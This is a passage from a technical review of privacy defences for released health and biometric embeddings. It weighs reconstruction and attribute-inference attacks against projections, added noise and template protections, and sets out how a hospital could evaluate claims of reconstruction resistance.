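Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TrustCLIP*, come closer to the minimax problem, because they train their projection directly against a reconstruction attack. It protects the output of CLIP, a widely used image encoder. CLIP turns a picture into 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, about 263,000 numbers in all, which is far more than the few thousand in most of the embeddings that hospitals might share. The projection adds a learned correction to each vector:

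P(z) = z + f(z)

Here f is a small neural network. In one version, f starts close to zero so that training begins with nearly unchanged features.

The attacker is IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets the image generator Stable Diffusion generate images from CLIP's output. Athanasiou and colleagues kept the attacker frozen while they trained the projection, because training both at once can be unstable. They then retrained the attacker on the protected features.

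They tested the method on photographs of 397 kinds of scene. Some show hospital rooms and operating theatres, but none are medical images. Accuracy at naming the scene was 83.4% without protection. It stayed within one percentage point of that with six of the eight versions of the projection, and fell to 81.4% and 78.5% with the other two.

The table shows how closely the reconstructions matched the originals, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A higher value means a closer match, and a fall of 3 means the squared error roughly doubled.

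| Use of the features | Attacker | PSNR, unprotected | PSNR, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming scenes | IP-Adapter, frozen | 13.58 | 10.62 |
| Naming scenes | IP-Adapter, retrained | 13.58 | 11.04 |
| Naming scenes | Simple convolutional decoder | 14.40 | 13.77 |
| Answering questions about images | IP-Adapter, retrained | 10.57 | 10.42 |

Retraining recovered only about a seventh of what IP-Adapter had lost, so the projection does more than reverse signs. Longer training and larger attack networks brought little further improvement. In the example pictures, people become vague silhouettes, but the layout of the room remains visible.

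The defence seems weaker against the convolutional decoder, a plain network with about 10 million weights and no image generator behind it. It raised the decoder's squared error by only about 16%, and by this measure the decoder reconstructed protected pictures slightly better than IP-Adapter reconstructed unprotected ones. Athanasiou and colleagues count the decoder as another failed attack, because its reconstructions were poor even without the defence. Blurry pictures with roughly the right colours can also score well on PSNR, which is calculated from squared error, so a good score need not mean that a face is recognisable. But on DreamSim, a measure of how different two pictures look to people, the distance between the decoder's reconstructions and the originals rose only from 0.36 to 0.45, while IP-Adapter's rose from 0.21 to as much as 0.80. Much of the apparent protection seems specific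 to the kind of attacker that the projection was trained against.

The researchers cite the data-processing inequality to argue that the defence should work against any attacker. The inequality implies that no decoder can recover more about an image than the protected features contain, but it does not show that the protected features contain less than the original ones. P adds a correction to each vector and leaves its length unchanged, so the operation may well be reversible.

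#### General-purpose features

The protection was much weaker when the features had to serve many purposes. The researchers built the projection into LLaVA-SP, a language model that answers questions about images. With an attacker retrained for each system, the main version increased the DreamSim distance only from 0.32 to 0.39, and similar versions tested in the appendix reached 0.43. Accuracy on a standard set of questions fell from 79.2% to 76.3%. Another version, which did not start from unchanged features, reached a distance of 0.62, but its score on a test of combined skills dropped from 33.8 to 27.8. This fits the theorems of Carlini and colleagues, under which an encoding useful for many unrelated tasks cannot hide much.

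TrustCLIP relies on the idea that useful tasks need the broad content of an image, while reconstruction also needs fine detail. Its question-answering results support this. On one benchmark, performance fell by an average of 1.9% on broad tasks and 11.1% on detailed ones such as counting objects and reading text. This may be a serious drawback for medical images, because radiologists often look for a small nodule or a hairline fracture, and the projection could remove the detail needed for a diagnosis. A hospital would have to measure that loss on its own task.

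Another experiment measured what information remains in protected features extracted from face images. Software found a face in 70.2% of reconstructions from unprotected features and in 19.8% from protected ones. A simple classifier could still read hair colour from the protected features with 89.9% accuracy, compared with 91.4% from the unprotected ones. The researchers count this as a success because they wanted to preserve such attributes. For a hospital, the equivalent might be a patient's sex or the presence of a chest tube, which it may want to hide.

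### Latent space projection

Krishnamoorthy (2025), in *Data Obfuscation Through Latent Space Projection for Privacy-Preserving AI Governance*, proposes a trained projection for sensitive data and includes cancer diagnosis as a case study. An encoder F turns the input into a shorter vector, and a decoder D rebuilds the input from it. A third network, Q, tries to predict a sensitive attribute s from the same vector. In simplified form, the training solves

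min over F and D, max over Q, of E[ L_rec(x, D(F(x))) − λ L_attr(s, Q(F(x))) ]

This method is trained to reduce reconstruction error while hiding only the chosen attribute, whereas TrustCLIP is trained to increase that error. The defender also trains a decoder, D, and anyone who obtains it and the released vectors can rebuild an approximation of the patients' data. Krishnamoorthy suggests that the vectors may be difficult to invert without knowledge of the encoding process, but an attacker could train a substitute for D from known pairs of data and vectors.

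The method divides the vector into a sensitive part and a non-sensitive part, and the decoder is supposed to work mainly from the non-sensitive part. This is a defence against attribute inference. The abstract reports 98.7% accuracy in image classification and "97.3% effectiveness" against attempts to infer sensitive attributes. It does not define effectiveness or give the accuracy without protection, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the method reduces leakage or utility. If 97.3% were the share of wrong answers about a yes-or-no attribute, the attacker could reverse every answer and be right 97.3% of the time.

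Accurate reconstruction by the decoder also makes it harder to hide patients' sex, because haemoglobin and creatinine differ, on average, between men and women. Even if Q could not predict sex during training, an attacker could rebuild the blood results and train a new classifier on them.

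## Can added noise give a guarantee that projection alone cannot?

Added noise can provide differential privacy, a formal limit on how much a release can reveal, which a fixed, known projection cannot provide alone. But the noise needed to hide a whole record tends to make the vector useless, so researchers who protect embeddings have mostly settled for weaker guarantees. Some of these formally allow so much leakage that confidence in the protection depends on how well the attacks were tested.

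### What differential privacy requires

Suppose a hospital releases M(x), where x is a patient's data and M includes a random step. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set O of possible outputs and every pair of neighbouring inputs x and x′,

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O] + δ

In local differential privacy, which suits a vector released on its own, any two inputs count as neighbours. With δ = 0, the release can multiply an attacker's odds that the input was x rather than x′ by at most e^ε. An attacker who initially thinks two patients are equally likely can become at most 52.5% sure of one of them if ε is 0.1, and 73% sure if ε is 1. If ε is 10, the limit is 99.995%, which is too high to guarantee much protection. A small δ allows a small chance that the limit fails.

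A fixed projection always turns x into the same vector, Px. If two patients' projected vectors differ and O contains only the first patient's projected vector, the probabilities are 1 and 0, and the inequality becomes 1 ≤ δ for every ε. This holds however few dimensions remain, unless P sends every patient to the same vector. It also holds for the trained projections in the previous section once their weights are fixed.

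### Project, bound the change, add noise

Kenthapadi, Mironov and colleagues (2012), in *Privacy via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform*, combined random projection with noise so that outsiders could estimate how similar people are. Each person's record is a list of ones and zeros, like a list of diagnosis codes. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a random matrix P with k rows and one column per attribute, and compute y = Px.
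2. Find the sensitivity w, which is the length of the longest column of P. Changing one attribute adds or subtracts one column, so it moves y by at most w.
3. Add independent, normally distributed noise to every number in y, with a standard deviation of at least σ = w √(2(ln(1/(2δ)) + ε)) / ε.
4. Publish the noisy vectors, along with P.

The formula for σ does not contain k because normal noise is the same in every direction, so the proof can rotate the axes until the two possible values of y differ in only one coordinate. If every entry of P is 1/√k or −1/√k, each column has length 1, and ε = 1 with δ = 0.00001 requires σ ≈ 4.9. Known pairs no longer put other patients at risk, because P is already public and each patient gets fresh noise.

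The guarantee comes entirely from the noise. Changing one attribute also moves the unprojected record by 1, so the same σ would protect that too. Projection helps because it leaves fewer noisy numbers. To estimate the squared distance between two people, a recipient takes the squared distance between their noisy vectors and subtracts 2kσ², the average contribution of the noise. For a normally distributed P, the estimate is right on average and has a variance of

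2r⁴/k + 8σ²r² + 8σ⁴k

where r is the true distance. The last term grows with the number of dimensions.

An earlier section described a patient with ten of 10,000 possible codes, whose list an attacker could recover exactly from 379 projected numbers. Those numbers have a typical size of 0.16, so noise of 4.9 would defeat that attack, but it would also make estimates of the distance between patients too inaccurate to be useful. Two patients with no codes in common have a squared distance of 20, and the estimate of it would have a standard deviation of about 1,300. With ε = 10, the standard deviation falls to about 24, which is still larger than the squared distance. At that setting, an attacker who knew the rest of a patient's record could detect one missing code with an AUROC of 0.86.

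Even this guarantee covers only one attribute of one person. If two patients have no codes in common, hiding which of them a vector belongs to would take about 4.5 times as much noise. Related entries are also a problem, because a diabetes code, a metformin prescription and a high glucose result each give the attacker separate evidence of the same disease.

### Bounding the attacker's average error

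Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, asked how close a reconstruction can come to the original on average. They add normal noise with standard deviation σ to an encoder's output. Let J be the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each output number for a small change in each input number. The Fisher information matrix is JᵀJ/σ². It is large in directions where a small change in the patient's data stands out from the noise. For an input of d numbers, an unbiased attacker's average squared error per number is at least

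dσ² / tr(JᵀJ)

An attacker is unbiased if their estimates, averaged over the noise, equal the true values for every possible patient. Real attackers rarely are, because their priors pull the estimates towards typical patients. Maeng and colleagues therefore used a result called the van Trees inequality to derive a bound for any attacker:

d / (E[tr(JᵀJ)]/σ² + tr(Q))

Q is the Fisher information of the data's own distribution, and is larger when the attacker can guess the data more precisely in advance.

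Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, tightened this bound by treating each direction separately:

(1/d) tr[(E[JᵀJ]/σ² + Q)⁻¹]

The two standardised laboratory values from the section on projection show the difference. They have a correlation of 0.9, and the hospital releases only their scaled sum. The table gives the lowest average squared error that each formula allows, compared with an error of 1 from guessing the average for every patient.

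| Noise (σ) | Unbiased attackers only | Any attacker, Maeng and colleagues | Any attacker, Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

If the values are normally distributed, the last column gives the best attacker's exact error. The unbiased bound would therefore overstate the hospital's protection. With σ = 0.5, it puts the error at 0.50 or more, but a real attacker could get it down to 0.16.

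The first row shows that projection without noise can guarantee some reconstruction error. The error of 0.05 arises because the projection removes the difference between the two values. Hwang and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this error for encoders without noise. The bound is zero if the encoder responds, for at least some inputs, to changes in every direction, as a rotation does. It also requires data that vary continuously, which lists of codes do not, so it does not contradict the exact recovery of sparse records.

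For real data, someone has to estimate Q, and a poor estimate can make the bound wrong. Maeng and colleagues tested their bound on small images of digits and objects. It held when they first added a lot of noise to the images, but an attack beat it when they added much less. Hwang and colleagues used a better estimate, and no attack beat their bounds at the recommended settings. Neither group used health data. Both bounds are averages over the whole population, so some patients' data may be much easier to reconstruct.

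The loss of accuracy depends on where the noise is added. Maeng and colleagues set the noise so that the unbiased bound was 10 and tested an image classifier that was 92.7% accurate without it. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when they added the noise after the first layer, but only to 92.4% when they added it much later in the network. Both results relied on training designed to cope with noise. Without that training, noise after the first layer reduced accuracy to 10.7%, about the same as guessing among the ten categories.

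### Smaller amounts of noise on text embeddings

Changing one word of a clinical note can alter every number in its embedding. Two embeddings of length 1 can be as far as 2 apart, so local differential privacy with ε = 1 needs noise of about 9.7 per number, whereas a typical number in a 768-number embedding is 0.04. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a strong differential-privacy guarantee is incompatible with useful encodings of individual records, based on limits proved by Carlini and colleagues.

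Much smaller amounts of noise can still disrupt a particular attack. According to *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, noise makes Vec2Text less effective, but ZSInvert still works with noise of up to 0.01 per number. Vec2Text learned from clean embeddings how to correct its guesses, whereas ZSInvert ranks candidate texts by their similarity to the target. If the embeddings have length 1, noise of 0.01 changes each similarity by only about 0.01. A search engine ranks documents by the same comparison, so noise that leaves search usable will tend to leave this attack usable too. Under Kenthapadi and colleagues' formula, this noise corresponds to an ε of about 80,000.

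#### SPARSE

Metric differential privacy relaxes the standard guarantee by replacing e^ε with e^(ε·d(x, x′)), where d is the distance between the two inputs, so only similar inputs have to be hard to tell apart. The usual method adds noise of the same strength in every direction. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPARSE, which instead adds more noise to the dimensions that carry the sensitive information. It learns which dimensions those are by comparing the embeddings of sentences with and without chosen words.

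They tested it on sentences averaging 15 words from MIMIC-III notes, and retrained Vec2Text on each defence's noisy embeddings. The table gives the percentage of sensitive words that appeared in the reconstructions, with ε = 10 for all three defences. Only the Laplace and Purkayastha methods do not target particular dimensions.

| Information | No defence | Laplace | Purkayastha | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
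| Age | 58.5% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 29.0% |
| Sex | 88.4% | 43.4% | 43.4% | 28.5% |
| Disease | 70.4% | 23.3% | 22.9% | 18.3% |
| Symptom | 82.8% | 38.2% | 31.3% | 29.4% |

The result for sex overstates the protection, because a reconstruction that mentions no sex counts as a failure, but an attacker who guessed would be right about half the time. A classifier trained to choose between male and female would be a fairer test. Vec2Text may also be the wrong attack for noisy embeddings. On general sentences protected by SPARSE, it recovered 19.3% of sensitive words, while a simple network that detected individual words recovered 29.6%. Without noise, Vec2Text was the stronger attack.

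Tsai and colleagues did not measure utility on MIMIC-III. Their closest test of utility on medical text used search queries from NFCorpus, which averaged about three words. With ε = 10, SPARSE cut the leakage of sensitive words from 88% to 12% and reduced search quality (nDCG@10) from 0.316 to 0.296. With the Laplace method, leakage was 30% and search quality was 0.273. With ε = 40, SPARSE barely affected search quality, but 67% of the sensitive words leaked.

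Using the same ε gives the three methods similar amounts of noise but different guarantees. SPARSE's distance measure can multiply the effective ε by up to 1,000 in dimensions it treats as harmless, so information that nobody listed as sensitive gets little protection. When the researchers protected the names of weekdays, leakage of those names fell by 76%, but leakage of unrelated words fell by only 12%. A hospital that listed diseases but not surnames could expose the surnames.

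#### PPFT

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes PPFT, a method for protecting questions that people send to a language model in the cloud. The user's device encodes the question as vectors, averages them in groups of four, adds noise and sends the results. The model on the server learns to answer from the noisy vectors. The medical test questions gave the age, sex, history and symptoms of invented patients, and the model had to diagnose them.

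In the main experiment, the attacker trained a decoder on clean embeddings and then applied it to noisy ones. Its ROUGE-L score stayed below 25 out of 100 at the noise level used in practice. Because this decoder was not trained on noise, it decodes the noise as part of the message. As with the trained projections, the fairer test is to train the decoder on protected embeddings. When Yoon and colleagues did this, the score rose to 44. Averaging in groups of 16 lowered it to 18, but groups that large also reduced accuracy in a test on legal questions from 90% to 76%.

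Even the score of 44 is a poor measure of how much patient information leaked, because every question follows the same pattern, beginning with something like "A 27-year-old male has a history of". A text with only the pattern's fixed wording would score about 60 on one of the paper's examples, so these decoders had not learned to copy the pattern reliably. In the main experiment, the attacker recovered 10% of symptoms, 1% of medical history and 59% of patients' sexes. The researchers give no such breakdown for the decoder trained on noisy embeddings, only two examples in which it got the age, sex and most of the history wrong.

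PPFT's formal guarantee adds almost no protection. It uses ε = 75, and two vectors of length 1 can be up to 2 apart, so the guarantee allows a single vector to change an attacker's odds by a factor of e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵. One changed word can affect several vectors, and their exponents add up. The noise still reduced diagnostic accuracy with the larger of two language models, from 93% to 59% on one set of medical questions and from 90% to 70% on another. The server also generates the answer, so its operator can see the suggested diagnosis even if the noise hides the question.

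### Several releases about one patient

All of these guarantees weaken when a hospital releases more than one vector about the same patient. Under differential privacy, the values of ε add up, so 12 monthly releases at ε = 1 each have a combined guarantee of only ε = 12. Kenthapadi and colleagues avoid this by publishing each vector once, after which people can analyse it as often as they like without weakening the guarantee. That works for a fixed dataset, but a patient in treatment has new results every few weeks, which a single release would not include.

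Fisher information adds up across releases in the same way. Suppose the hospital releases the scaled sum of the two laboratory values every month with fresh noise of σ = 0.5, and the patient's values stay the same. After 12 months, an attacker who averages the releases can reduce the error from 0.16 to 0.06. The error cannot fall below 0.05, because every release omits the difference between the two values. That limit disappears if the hospital draws a new projection each month. For example, releasing the sum in January and the difference in February gives the attacker noisy estimates of both values.

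## If the input cannot be rebuilt, what can still leak?

An embedding can resist reconstruction and still reveal a patient's identity, sex or diagnosis. With enough DNABERT-2 embeddings, an attacker could identify people without rebuilding any variant window exactly. Researchers can also overstate leakage by counting correct predictions that the attacker could have made without the embedding.

### Four standard tests of EEG embeddings

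In June 2026, Tai published an audit of three EEG encoders, BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT, to find out whether standard privacy tests miss some kinds of leakage. The main data were 400 short stretches of EEG from 20 people. The audit covers four standard tests:

- For reconstruction, Tai checked whether neighbouring stretches of the raw signal were near-copies of each other, and found none that were.
- For membership inference, Tai trained small classifiers on the embeddings and tried to tell which examples they had trained on. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.70 across datasets. The encoders stayed fixed, so this reveals nothing about the people whose data trained the encoders.
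- For linkage, Tai matched each embedding to the person whose average embedding was closest. The match was right 95% of the time for BIOT, 76% for LaBraM and 47% for EEGPT, compared with 5% for guessing.
- For differential privacy, Tai added noise while training a classifier on the embeddings, which limits what the classifier can reveal about any one training example.

Tai argues that each of these tests, used alone, could lead someone to release embeddings that still leak. The reconstruction test is too weak to support a release, because nobody trained a decoder to rebuild the signal. The linkage results are a reason to withhold the embeddings, at least from anyone who has other recordings of the same people. But the stretches being matched came from the same recording run, so the attack may have relied partly on the conditions of that run, such as how the electrodes were fitted. On a sleep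 dataset of 13 people, linkage with LaBraM embeddings succeeded only 20% of the time.

### Recovering frequency content from strangers' embeddings

Tai was most interested in the leak described earlier, in which decoders recovered the signal's frequency content from the embeddings. In one test, Tai trained and tested the decoders on different stretches of EEG from the same people. In the other, Tai trained them on data from 13 people and tested them on data from the other seven, so the decoders could not succeed by recognising people from the training data.

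Each decoder also had to beat two controls. One replaced the embeddings with random numbers, and the other shuffled them so that each recording had another recording's embedding. Tai's measure of leakage is

gain = corr(a, g(e)) − max corr(a, g(c))

where a is the true frequency content, g is the decoder, e is the real embedding and c is a control. A decoder that always predicts a typical EEG gains nothing, because it does equally well with shuffled embeddings.

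The table gives the gains for one type of neural decoder. EEGMMI is the main dataset.

| Encoder and data | Same people in training and test | Different people (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| BIOT, EEGMMI | 0.75 | 0.40 (0.31 to 0.49) |
| LaBraM, EEGMMI | 0.49 | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.39) |
| EEGPT, EEGMMI | 0.55 | 0.39 (0.28 to 0.49) |
| LaBraM, sleep recordings | 0.48 | 0.45 (0.39 to 0.51) |
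| LaBraM, children's recordings | 0.60 | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46) |

The embeddings reveal something about people who were not in the decoder's training data. The leakage is moderate, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variance. The intervals come from five random splits of the same small group, so they are a poor guide to how the results would vary in a new group of patients.

Even frequency content can reveal a person's state. A simple classifier used LaBraM embeddings to identify which of five sleep stages a person was in, and it was right 70% of the time for people outside the training data. Always guessing the most common stage would have been right 50% of the time.

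#### Using one encoder's decoder on another

Tai also measured the gain from the attack described earlier, which uses a linear bridge to apply a ridge decoder trained for one encoder to another encoder's embeddings. Tai fitted the bridge and decoder on the training group and tested them on the other people.

| Embeddings attacked | Decoder trained on | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
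| BIOT | LaBraM | 0.43 (0.28 to 0.57) |
| BIOT | EEGPT | 0.44 (0.29 to 0.58) |
| EEGPT | BIOT | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.47) |
| EEGPT | LaBraM | 0.37 (0.30 to 0.43) |
| LaBraM | BIOT | 0.29 (0.19 to 0.40) |
| LaBraM | EEGPT | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.41) |

The gain depended mainly on which encoder was attacked, and hardly at all on which one supplied the decoder. The bridge gives an attacker little new power, though, because fitting it requires recordings that the attacker can run through both encoders. Anyone with those recordings could calculate their frequency content and train a decoder for the target encoder directly.

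### What the defences changed

Tai shortened the embeddings to 16 numbers, which left linkage at 77%. Randomly dropping numbers from the embeddings left it at 67% at the strongest setting. Frequency content could still be decoded in both cases, although the paper does not give the size of the gain.

A theorem in the paper explains why shortening may not help. Suppose an embedding is e = Ua + h, where a contains d attributes, U spreads them across the embedding and h is everything else. After a projection P, the attacker sees

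Pe = PUa + Ph

If the columns of PU are linearly independent and Ph is at right angles to all of them, the attacker can recover the attributes exactly:

a = [(PU)ᵀPU]⁻¹(PU)ᵀPe

This is possible even when the projection keeps as few as d numbers, however long the original embedding was. In practice, Ph will usually overlap with the columns of PU, which adds error, so a shorter vector may still hide some of the attributes. The theorem shows only that having few dimensions does not guarantee privacy.

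Noise had different effects on the two kinds of leak. At the highest level reported, linkage with BIOT embeddings fell from above 90% to 26%, but the gain for frequency content fell only from 0.84 to about 0.35. (Both figures are for new stretches of EEG from people in the training data.) Under a simplified model, Tai shows that the correlation between the true and decoded attributes is

1 / √(1 + σ²/α)

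where σ² is the variance of the noise and α is the strength of the attributes in the embedding. With σ² equal to α, the correlation is still 0.71. Linkage is more fragile because a modest error can make another person the closest match.

Tai also tested an attacker who knew the noise level and gave less weight to the noisier numbers in the embedding. With the most noise, this attacker told sleep from wakefulness with a balanced accuracy of 81.7%, compared with 79.9% for one who ignored the noise. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each category, so guessing scores 50% here.) The improvement is small, but this was not a demanding test of the defence, because a linear classifier can already learn most of these weights from noisy examples.

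The test of differentially private training is even weaker evidence about the embeddings. The classifier told sleep from wakefulness with a balanced accuracy of 90.9% at ε = 4 and 64.2% at ε = 1, compared with 91.2% without differential privacy. Tai concludes that no setting stopped the leak while keeping the classifier useful, but the leak and the useful task were the same here, so no setting could have done both. This kind of training also leaves the released embeddings unchanged, so an attacker who has them can train a classifier without noise.

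Tai states that the audit does not show that anyone can recover the EEG waveform or identify a person for whom the attacker has no reference recordings. Whether the waveform can be reconstructed remains open, so the first limit is not evidence that reconstruction fails.

### When a correct prediction is not a leak

Tai's controls guard against attributing a guess to the embedding when the attacker could have made it without the embedding. A long dispute over a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

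The right dose of warfarin depends partly on a patient's genes. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a linear model that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, age, height and other details. They asked whether an attacker could run it in reverse. The attacker knows the model, the patient's actual dose, some background facts and how common each value is in the population. For each possible genotype t, they consider every record x that has this genotype and fits the known facts, and add up

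score(t) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · …

Here f(x) is the dose the model predicts, and π(y, f(x)) is how likely the actual dose y is, given that prediction. The other terms measure how common each value in the record is. The attacker chooses the genotype with the highest score.

The attack guessed patients' genotypes for the gene VKORC1 correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. For another gene, CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common genotype, which was right 75% of the time. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that publishing the model put patients' genetic privacy at risk.

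Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, responded to attacks of this kind in a 2016 blog post. He distinguished between secrets that people can keep by withholding their data and facts that others could infer without it. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument about US census data. To call such inferences privacy violations, they write, is "to define science to be a privacy attack". For example, medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a man smokes can infer that he has a higher risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, because the inference can be made whether or not he took part in them.

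The warfarin study allows a test of this objection, because the researchers also ran the attack on 853 patients whose data was not used to train the model. Its accuracy for VKORC1 was only 3 percentage points lower for these patients, so roughly 19 of the 22 points gained over guessing came from general links between genes and doses. Fredrikson and colleagues considered the remaining gap a leak about the training patients, because it persisted when they divided the data in other ways. Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, call the gap negligible. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) notes that an attacker could measure it only if they already knew which patients were in the training data.

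McSherry's objection is a convincing defence of publishing the model, but it does not justify releasing data about the patient. The attack works on a particular person because the attacker knows that person's dose. Patients can make their genotype harder to guess by keeping their dose private, even though they cannot stop researchers from discovering how VKORC1 affects warfarin. Like the dose, an embedding comes from one patient, and an attacker can interpret it using general knowledge. Embeddings are therefore not safe to release just because an attack works equally well on people outside the encoder's training data.

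#### Comparing an attack with imputation

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) proposed a stricter baseline than guessing the most common value. The baseline attacker has no access to the model under attack and imputes the missing attribute with a neural network trained on similar records.

They used Texas hospital records to train a model that predicts which operation a patient had, then tried to infer whether patients were Hispanic. Always answering no was right 72% of the time, and so was imputation. Three attacks that queried the model were right only 58% to 64% of the time. A fourth, which combined the model's output with imputation, reached 74%. The accuracy of these attacks therefore doesn't show that the model leaked much about the patients it was trained on.

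The baseline was much weaker when the attacker had few records to learn from. In another test, the attacker picked the 100 patients who seemed most likely to be Hispanic, and the table shows how many picks were right. Random choices would be right about 28% of the time.

| Records available to the attacker | Imputation | Attack using the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 51% |
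| 50 | 24% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records already knew the general patterns and gained almost nothing from the model, while one with only 50 learned patterns from it that they could not have learned alone. Jayaraman and Evans therefore argue that population patterns are not always harmless. They cite Graham Cormode's view that a model creates a privacy risk if it helps someone infer things about a person more accurately, even if that person was not in the training data.

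### Separating what the vector reveals from what the population reveals

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a certain condition. An attacker can be 90% accurate without any embeddings by guessing that no one has it, but this identifies none of the 100 patients who do. The table compares this attacker with two hypothetical ones who know more.

| What the attacker uses | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
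|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and always answers no | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Age and current drugs | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| Age, current drugs and the embedding | 80 | 50 | 93% |

The first two attackers have the same accuracy, although the second correctly flags half of the patients with the condition. The third attacker correctly flags 30 more patients than the second with the same number of false alarms, and this difference is the embedding's contribution. Comparing the third attacker with the first would wrongly attribute all 80 correctly flagged patients to the embedding.

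*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, the study of chest tubes described earlier, made a similar comparison. In general, if s is the sensitive attribute, k is what the attacker already knows about the patient and e is the embedding, the embedding's contribution is the mutual information between s and e, given k:

I(s; e | k) = H(s | k) − H(s | k, e)

H is again the attacker's uncertainty. This measure follows an old principle that *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the Dalenius desideratum. The principle is that a model should reveal no more about its input than people would have known without applying the model. A useful embedding can rarely meet that standard fully, but the formula measures how far it falls short.

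Both attackers in this comparison should have the other patients' embeddings and any associated labels. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that if we only compare an attacker's knowledge before and after a release, every general fact they learn counts as a privacy violation. If both attackers can learn how a disease usually appears from other patients' embeddings, any remaining difference between them must come from the target patient's own vector.

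Tai's controls show that the decoder used the embedding, but not that it got anything from it beyond the person's age, which affects the frequency content of an EEG and which an attacker may already know. A stricter control would shuffle embeddings only among people of similar age and sex. If the decoder still did better with the correct embedding, the embedding would be revealing something beyond age and sex.

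## What would a claim of reconstruction resistance have to show?

A claim of reconstruction resistance covers every attacker of a stated kind, but an experiment can only show that particular attacks failed. A good evaluation protocol can narrow that gap. Much of what it needs comes from two fields with the same problem: research on misleading evaluations of privacy defences, and the protection of biometric templates, which are the face or fingerprint embeddings that recognition systems store.

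### A warning from face recognition

PolyProtect is a method for protecting face embeddings that also shortens them. It takes the numbers in an embedding in groups of five and replaces each group with a single number:

p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + … + c₅v₅^e₅

The coefficients c are whole numbers between −50 and 50, and the exponents e are the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. Together they form a key that is different for each person. If the groups do not overlap, an embedding of 512 numbers is reduced to 103 numbers.

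An attacker who knows the key has 103 equations in 512 unknowns, so infinitely many embeddings fit. PolyProtect's designers concluded that inverting it was impossible in theory. They also tried to invert it using software that searched for an embedding whose protected version was close to the stolen one in Euclidean distance.

Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, noticed that face recognition systems compare only the directions of embeddings. They changed the software to match direction and ignore length. With random keys that the attacker knew, between 68.5% and 96.3% of the recovered embeddings were close enough to pass as the right person, depending on the encoder and the photographs. (The system's threshold would wrongly accept 0.1% of pairs of strangers.)

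The equations still had infinitely many solutions, but the attacker needed only one that was close enough. The designers' algebra was correct, but their experiment tested the wrong thing.

### Decide what to protect, and from whom

ISO (2022), the international standards body, sets requirements for protecting biometric data in a standard called ISO/IEC 24745. Three of them apply well to health embeddings:

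- Irreversibility means that nobody can feasibly reconstruct the original data from the protected vector and any auxiliary data stored with it.
- Unlinkability means that nobody can tell that two protected vectors, made with different keys, came from the same person.
- Renewability means that the owner can cancel a stolen vector and issue a new one from the same original.

A defence can meet the first requirement and still expose attributes. In *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues tested PolyProtect and two other template protections. They describe all three as effective against inversion, but could still infer people's age, gender and ethnicity from the protected vectors. They also tried PolyProtect on embeddings of medical images, because medicine has no established template protection.

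Before running any attacks, a hospital should therefore write down each item it wants to protect and what would count as recovering it. Recovery might mean estimating a patient's creatinine to within 10%, detecting an HIV diagnosis or getting a surname exactly right. An evaluator who chooses the criterion afterwards can pick one that the defence passes.

### Give the attacker more knowledge in steps

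A defence that works against an outsider may fail once a few records leak, so the evaluator should repeat the attacks, giving the attacker more knowledge each time.

| What the attacker has | What to test |
|---|---|
| Similar patients' data only | Attacks that compare the overall statistics of the two datasets, as well as surrogate encoders |
| A few known pairs | Linkage as well as reconstruction, since an attacker needs fewer pairs for it |
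| Many known pairs | At least as many pairs as the released vector has numbers, then several times more |
| The projection itself | Unlimited pairs that the attacker makes, and searches that follow gradients through the projection |

The first three levels match those of Wang and colleagues. Researchers need to choose the number of pairs carefully, because a study can stop just short of the number that would break the defence. The diabetes-record study, for example, never gave its attacker enough pairs to solve for the matrix.

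The last level resembles the full disclosure model in ISO/IEC 30136, a separate biometrics standard, in which the attacker knows the algorithm and all its parameters. *Deep Learning in the Field of Biometric Template Protection* (2023) notes that some schemes are no longer irreversible once the attacker has the key. A claim about such a scheme should state that it depends on the key staying secret. If the projection is public, the evaluator can skip the first three levels, because anyone can make as many pairs as they like.

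### Train new attacks on the protected vectors

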